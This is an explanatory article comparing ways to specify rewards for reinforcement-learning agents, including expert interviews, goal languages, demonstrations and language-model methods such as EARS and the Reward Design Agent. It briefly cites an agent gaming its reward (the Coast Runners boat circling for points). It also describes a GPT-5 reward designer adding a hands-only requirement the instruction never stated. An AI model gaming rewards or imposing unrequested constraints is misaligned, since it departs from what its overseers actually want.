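No single pair of weights fits all three answers in the table. The expert refused 8 minutes for one braking but accepted 20 for two, and those two answers conflict. Her "yes" to 5 minutes is compatible with either, so nobody needs to ask her about it again.

She may have made a mistake, or the second braking may matter more to her than the first, because one could be bad luck while two make passengers nervous. If the second does matter more, the first braking is worth between 5 and 8 minutes, and the second must be worth more than 12, since both together are worth more than 20. A reward that subtracts 1 point for each minute, 6 for the first braking and 15 for the second fits all three answers.

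Another possible explanation is that later minutes matter less, since ten more may make little difference once she has missed the start of a meeting. These explanations lead to different rewards, so the engineer has to ask her which is right.

Shi and Knox guarantee that answers don't conflict only by never asking about anything that earlier answers have settled. After "yes" to 5 minutes and "no" to 8, a ratio of 10 is already ruled out, so the software would not ask about 20 minutes for two brakings. It would ask about a ratio near 6.5 instead, so the contradiction would never come up.

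The size of the difference between the trips can then affect the result. Shi and Knox let the software scale this difference so that people can judge it easily. It could therefore ask about 6.5 minutes for one braking or 13 minutes for two, which are equivalent in a weighted sum. An expert who values the first braking at 6 minutes and the second at 15 would refuse 6.5 minutes for one but accept 13 for two. The estimate would settle at 6 minutes per braking if all the remaining questions involved one braking, and move towards 8 if they all involved two. Her answers would look consistent in both cases, but neither weight would describe what she wants.

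An early mistake causes similar trouble. Suppose she would give up at most 4 minutes but accidentally says "yes" to 5. The software then permanently rules out the true ratio. She says "no" to every later question, and the estimate ends up just above 5. When a long run of identical answers pushes the estimate up against the value from an earlier question, it is therefore a sign that the earlier answer may be wrong.

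A better safeguard is to include a few questions whose answers the software can already infer from earlier answers, such as the question about 20 minutes. If the expert's new answer contradicts an earlier one, the engineer knows to recheck the answers and the formula.

Another approach is to allow for mistakes. In some of their tests, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a common statistical model in which people usually, but not always, choose the option with the higher score:

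probability of choosing trip 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(score of trip 2 − score of trip 1))

The software searches for the weights that make the full set of answers most likely. If each minute subtracts 1 point, subtracting about 10 points per braking best fits the three answers. This contradicts the expert's refusal of 8 minutes, and an engineer who sees only the final weight has no reason to suspect that the answers conflict.

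### Asking only what affects the agent's behaviour

The answers to many questions about rewards make no difference to what the agent should do. Regan and Boutilier (2009) use this fact in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* to decide which questions to ask and when to stop.

Suppose the expert has said only that one hard braking is as bad as a delay of between 5 and 8 minutes, and the engineer has two policies. The gentle policy takes 31 minutes with no hard braking, and the brisk one takes 24 minutes with one hard braking.

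| | Gentle policy | Brisk policy |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost if a braking is worth 5 minutes | 31 | 29 |
| Total cost if a braking is worth 8 minutes | 31 | 32 |
| Largest possible regret | 2 | 1 |

Regan and Boutilier choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is a policy's shortfall from the best policy. Here that is the brisk policy. Whatever the expert's exact preference, the brisk policy is worse than the alternative by at most the equivalent of one minute. If that is close enough, the engineer can stop questioning the expert.

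A more cautious rule would compare only each policy's worst total penalty and choose the gentle policy, because its 31 is less than the other policy's 32. That choice could leave the passenger worse off by the equivalent of two minutes instead of one. In the researchers' tests, the cautious rule also led to less useful questions.

In each question, the expert judges whether the reward for a particular action in a particular situation is at least a certain amount. People find it hard to judge such numbers, so an interviewer can instead ask the expert to choose between that outcome for certain and a gamble, such as a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. The most useful questions are about rewards that are still uncertain and that the agent would often collect under its current policy or the strongest rival policy.

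Regan and Boutilier tried this on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. On average, the software found a nearly optimal policy with fewer than 50 questions, and needed fewer than 100 to prove that its policy was optimal. At the end, about two-thirds of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, but it no longer affected which policy was best. A larger problem, about sharing computing resources between two servers, had 900 unknown rewards. The regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the rewards.

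A computer programmed with the true reward answered all the questions correctly. Two hundred questions about gambles would be a lot to ask of a doctor, and the researchers left the problem of handling mistaken answers for future work. The calculations also require a model of how actions change the situation, and sepsis researchers can only estimate that model from records.

People also tend to confuse how good a situation is in itself with how good its consequences are. For example, someone who thinks of a drink as the way to the next meal may reward drinking itself, as some of Booth and colleagues' participants seem to have done. Regan and Boutilier name this confusion as one of the main difficulties of writing rewards. Their own questions don't solve it, but they suggest asking about whole trajectories or counts of important events instead. Shi and Knox, for example, ask about complete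 trips.

### Goals in words and ranges

Some experts may prefer to state a target rather than answer a series of comparisons. Zhao and Campos (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks*, describe a small goal language that they developed at Microsoft. It has five commands:

- *Reach*: get a value into a range as quickly as possible.
- *Drive*: get it into the range and keep it there as much as possible.
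- *Avoid*: keep it out of a range.
- *Minimize*: push it as low as possible.
- *Maximize*: push it as high as possible.

A user who chooses *minimize* or *maximize* also gives a bound that marks an acceptable result. A cooling plant manager could ask the agent to minimize energy, with anything below 500 kWh acceptable, and to drive the water temperature into the range 5 to 7°C. She doesn't have to write a formula or choose any weights.

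The software translates the commands into formal logic and then into a chart of stages, such as "pick up the ball" and "drop it at A". The reward depends on the current stage, so the agent can learn tasks in which the order matters. The 2021 version did not let users write "then" or "and", but the researchers had worked out how to translate both. When a goal is to minimize something, the run continues after the agent passes the bound, and the agent earns more reward for further improvement.

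The translation can still make a trade-off that the expert never saw. For a *minimize* goal, the score is the bound minus the actual value. When two goals must hold together, the reward is the smaller of their scores. Suppose the manager wants energy below 500 kWh and water below 7°C, and the plant is using 480 kWh with water at 6°C. The scores are 20 and 1, so the agent gets 1. It gains nothing by saving another 50 kWh, but cooling the water by one more degree doubles its reward. Recording the same energy in megawatt-hours changes the energy score to 0.02, so the agent can then increase its reward only by saving energy.

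An engineer can reduce this problem by putting the measurements on comparable scales, but she then has to decide what counts as comparable. Zhao and Campos acknowledge that the weakest goal can mask the others, and plan to try different ways of combining the goals.

In *Iterative Environment Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Goal-Oriented Specification*, Schwan and Glesner let experts arrange goals in a tree. A goal is a region of possible situations. If the agent should balance a pendulum, for example, the region is "within 15 degrees of upright and almost still". The agent gets 1 point for entering the region and loses 1 for leaving it. This stops it from collecting points by repeatedly going in and out, the way the boat in Coast Runners collected points by circling.

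The expert can split a goal into parts that must all be true at once. She can add a reward for getting closer to the goal, or a safety limit that the agent may break a set number of times. Software builds a training environment from the resulting tree of goals. Schwan and Glesner expect people to start with a simple tree, train an agent, look at the result and add detail where the agent needs more feedback.

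The researchers tested the method on four standard practice problems and report that agents can learn from such trees. But they wrote the trees themselves and took the goals from the original problems. For the pendulum, they trained agents with the existing reward and looked at where the agents ended up. Doctors and plant managers usually have no trusted reward to copy a goal from.

### Showing instead of telling

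An expert can also demonstrate the task. Lee and colleagues, who built the Reward Design Agent, explain that *inverse reinforcement learning* assumes the demonstrations are close to the best possible and searches for a reward function that scores them highly. If a driver regularly takes a route that is six minutes longer but avoids one hard braking, avoiding it seems to be worth at least six minutes to her. This conclusion is fair only if she knew about both routes and wasn't acting out of habit.

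The same behaviour can be optimal under many reward functions. If the reward is always zero, for example, all behaviour is optimal, including the demonstrations. Researchers therefore need further assumptions to choose among the reward functions. Lee and colleagues add that learning rewards from data requires carefully selected examples, and that engineers find the learned rewards hard to correct when the agent misbehaves.

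A program that treated the sepsis records as demonstrations of good behaviour would infer that leaving very low blood pressure untreated is often right, whether or not the doctors had good reasons for doing so.

| Method | What the expert has to supply | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing imaginary trips, by Shi and Knox | Reasons, causes and choices between two outcomes | A formula that doesn't fit her preferences, with no visible contradiction |
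| Limiting regret, by Regan and Boutilier | Yes-or-no answers about single rewards | Confusing a situation with what it leads to |
| Goal language, by Zhao and Campos | Values to watch and acceptable ranges | Trade-offs set by the translation or the units |
| Goal trees, by Schwan and Glesner | Exact regions that count as success, and limits | A wrong or incomplete definition of success |
| Demonstrations | Many examples of good behaviour | Learning habits and mistakes as if they were goals |

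### Two language models in place of an interview

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call their two-stage method EARS, short for Experience-free Autonomous Reward Specification. In the first stage, two copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, as stakeholder and facilitator, follow a fixed series of prompts:

1. List the objectives that people might have.
2. Keep those that the available data can measure.
3. Write a short piece of code for each measure.
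4. Guess the lowest and highest value that each measure could reach over a full run.

In the second stage, the software makes up outcomes by drawing random values from these ranges. It looks for a pair that the remaining possible reward functions would rank differently and asks the expert which outcome is better. The two outcomes differ in at most two measures, which should make them easier to compare but can hide preferences that depend on a third. For example, a health official may accept a stricter lockdown to prevent some critical cases only when hospitals are nearly full.

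The researchers tested EARS against known reward functions. When a language model answered the comparison questions, it used a written description of the goal. The researchers compared the learned reward with one that a language model wrote directly from the same description. The table gives the scores for insulin dosing. A score of 1 means that the learned reward ranks trajectories exactly as the true reward does, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

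| True goal and description | Direct writing | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Limit health risks, ordinary description | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Limit health risks, very detailed description | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Limit cost and deaths, ordinary description | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Limit cost and deaths, very detailed description | 0.84 | 0.95 |

These are averages of only three runs, and direct writing varied a lot from run to run. EARS also did better in most of the other comparisons, but direct writing did better with an ordinary description of one traffic goal.

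When the researchers skipped the conversation between the two models and generated outcomes from the raw data instead of the list of measures, the scores for insulin dosing fell from 0.74 to 0.44 for one goal and from 0.71 to 0.07 for the other. The raw data contain many variables unrelated to the goal, and the software used up questions on them. In this test, the answers to the questions came from the true reward.

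A high score means that the reward agrees with the test's formula, but the formula may not reflect good medicine. The formula for limiting cost and deaths subtracts points for insulin, low blood sugar and death, but not for high blood sugar unless the patient dies. An agent trained on a reward that matched it perfectly could leave a patient with dangerously high blood sugar to save money on insulin. No doctor took part in the work, though one would probably have objected to this formula.

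Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also used a language model to write the "ordinary" descriptions from a summary of the true reward. They believe a careful person could write something similar, but that person would have to know the goal without seeing the formula. A model given a summary of the true reward is less likely to leave out something important.

The researchers suggest a study with domain experts as a next step. They don't know whether people can make sensible choices between imaginary outcomes that may be physically impossible. The study would also need fewer questions than the main tests, which used 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons and took the answers from the true reward. A doctor who spent 15 seconds on each comparison would need more than eight hours for 2,000.

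### A language model that watches the agent

In the Reward Design Agent, a person writes an instruction, and GPT-5 breaks it into smaller steps and writes several reward functions. Agents train with each reward function in a simulator. GPT-5 then looks at images of the results, scores each step 0, 0.5 or 1, explains what went wrong and rewrites the reward. Lee and colleagues repeat this for five rounds.

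In the package-pushing task, the simulated humanoid pushed the package to the right place by leaning its body against it. GPT-5 flagged that the humanoid was not using both hands, and changed the reward so that pushing earned points only when both hands touched the package. Over the five rounds, the score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68. The older system, Eureka, which receives only numbers, reached 0.28.

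However, the instruction was to maintain contact with the package and didn't mention hands. GPT-5 added them when it broke the task into steps. This may be what the researchers wanted, but if a robot's hands were fragile, leaning on the package might be better. The system had no step for asking a person which was right.

Across four humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent scored 0.70 for following instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, but its success rate of 42% was slightly lower than Eureka's. In a separate test on two tasks, giving the model images of the robot's behaviour raised the score for following instructions from 0.35 to 0.82.

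Rewards written by people scored only 0.25 on the humanoid tasks. The comparison is unfair to them because they came with the benchmark, which had no written instructions. Lee and colleagues wrote the instructions later, and another language model, GPT-4.1, judged how well the robots followed them. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both come from OpenAI and may share some blind spots, which human judges could have helped to reveal.

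The method also depends on harm being visible, so it can detect a robot throwing a package but not a ventilator injuring a lung. It also requires a simulator, because one humanoid task takes 40 training runs (eight candidate rewards in each of five rounds).

### Rewards for the order of a task and for each step

An ordinary reward function can't express some instructions, however well someone translates them. Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry apples and eggs to the sink, alternating between the two. If the robot's state doesn't record what it carried last, no reward based only on its current state and action can express this rule.

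*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) uses two rewards instead. One is for choosing the next subtask and can depend on the previous subtask. The other is for how the robot carries out the current subtask, for example whether it keeps away from a stool while carrying an egg. An engineer could also add the last item to the robot's state, but would first have to notice it was missing.

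The researchers gave GPT-4o the instructions and parts of the simulator's code and asked it to write the rewards. They discarded code that didn't run and rewards that stopped the agent from finishing its task. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote ordinary rewards. The table shows how many of the agents that completed their tasks followed the instruction about order as well as possible.

| Task and instruction | Ordinary reward | Two-level reward |
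|---|---|---|
| Rescue: deliver all supplies of one type before starting another | 12.5% | 76.9% |
| Household: alternate between apples and eggs | 0% | 87.5% |
| Salad: chop the ingredients in a given order | 10.0% | 92.9% |

An ordinary reward could have expressed the order of chopping, but its code had to determine from coordinates which ingredient the robot was chopping. Only one of the ordinary rewards did this successfully. GPT-4o's task was much simpler when subtasks such as "chop onion" were already defined. However, it also received the two levels of instructions separately for the two-level rewards and as a single text for the ordinary ones, which may have contributed to the difference.

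Thirty people from an online panel then watched videos of the rescue and salad tasks and rated from 1 to 5 how well the agents followed the instructions. For the order of deliveries, the average ratings were 4.76 with two-level rewards and 2.42 with ordinary ones. For the order of chopping, they were 4.47 and 1.70. The ratings for avoiding dangerous areas in the rescue task were similar with both kinds of reward.

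The participants were not experts and didn't need to be, because they only compared the behaviour with a written instruction. The study shows that a language model can turn some clear instructions into working rewards. Qian and colleagues did not test whether people can write such instructions for their own work, or whether the instructions would be the right ones.

| Method | Work that the language model takes over | People who took part in the tests |
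|---|---|---|
| EARS, by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Listing objectives, choosing measures and making trade-offs | None as stakeholders |
| Reward Design Agent, by Lee and colleagues | Breaking down the instruction, writing the reward and judging behaviour | Researchers wrote the humanoid instructions |
| Two-level rewards, by Qian and colleagues | Writing the reward code | 30 people without special training rated videos |

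The third method mainly replaces an engineer's work, while the other two also replace some of the expert's judgements. A hospital could use EARS more cautiously by having the models suggest objectives and a doctor choose which to include. Bond and colleagues found that people recognise many of their own objectives only when they see them on a list. The doctor could also answer some of the comparison questions herself, and the engineer could check whether the model's answers matched hers.
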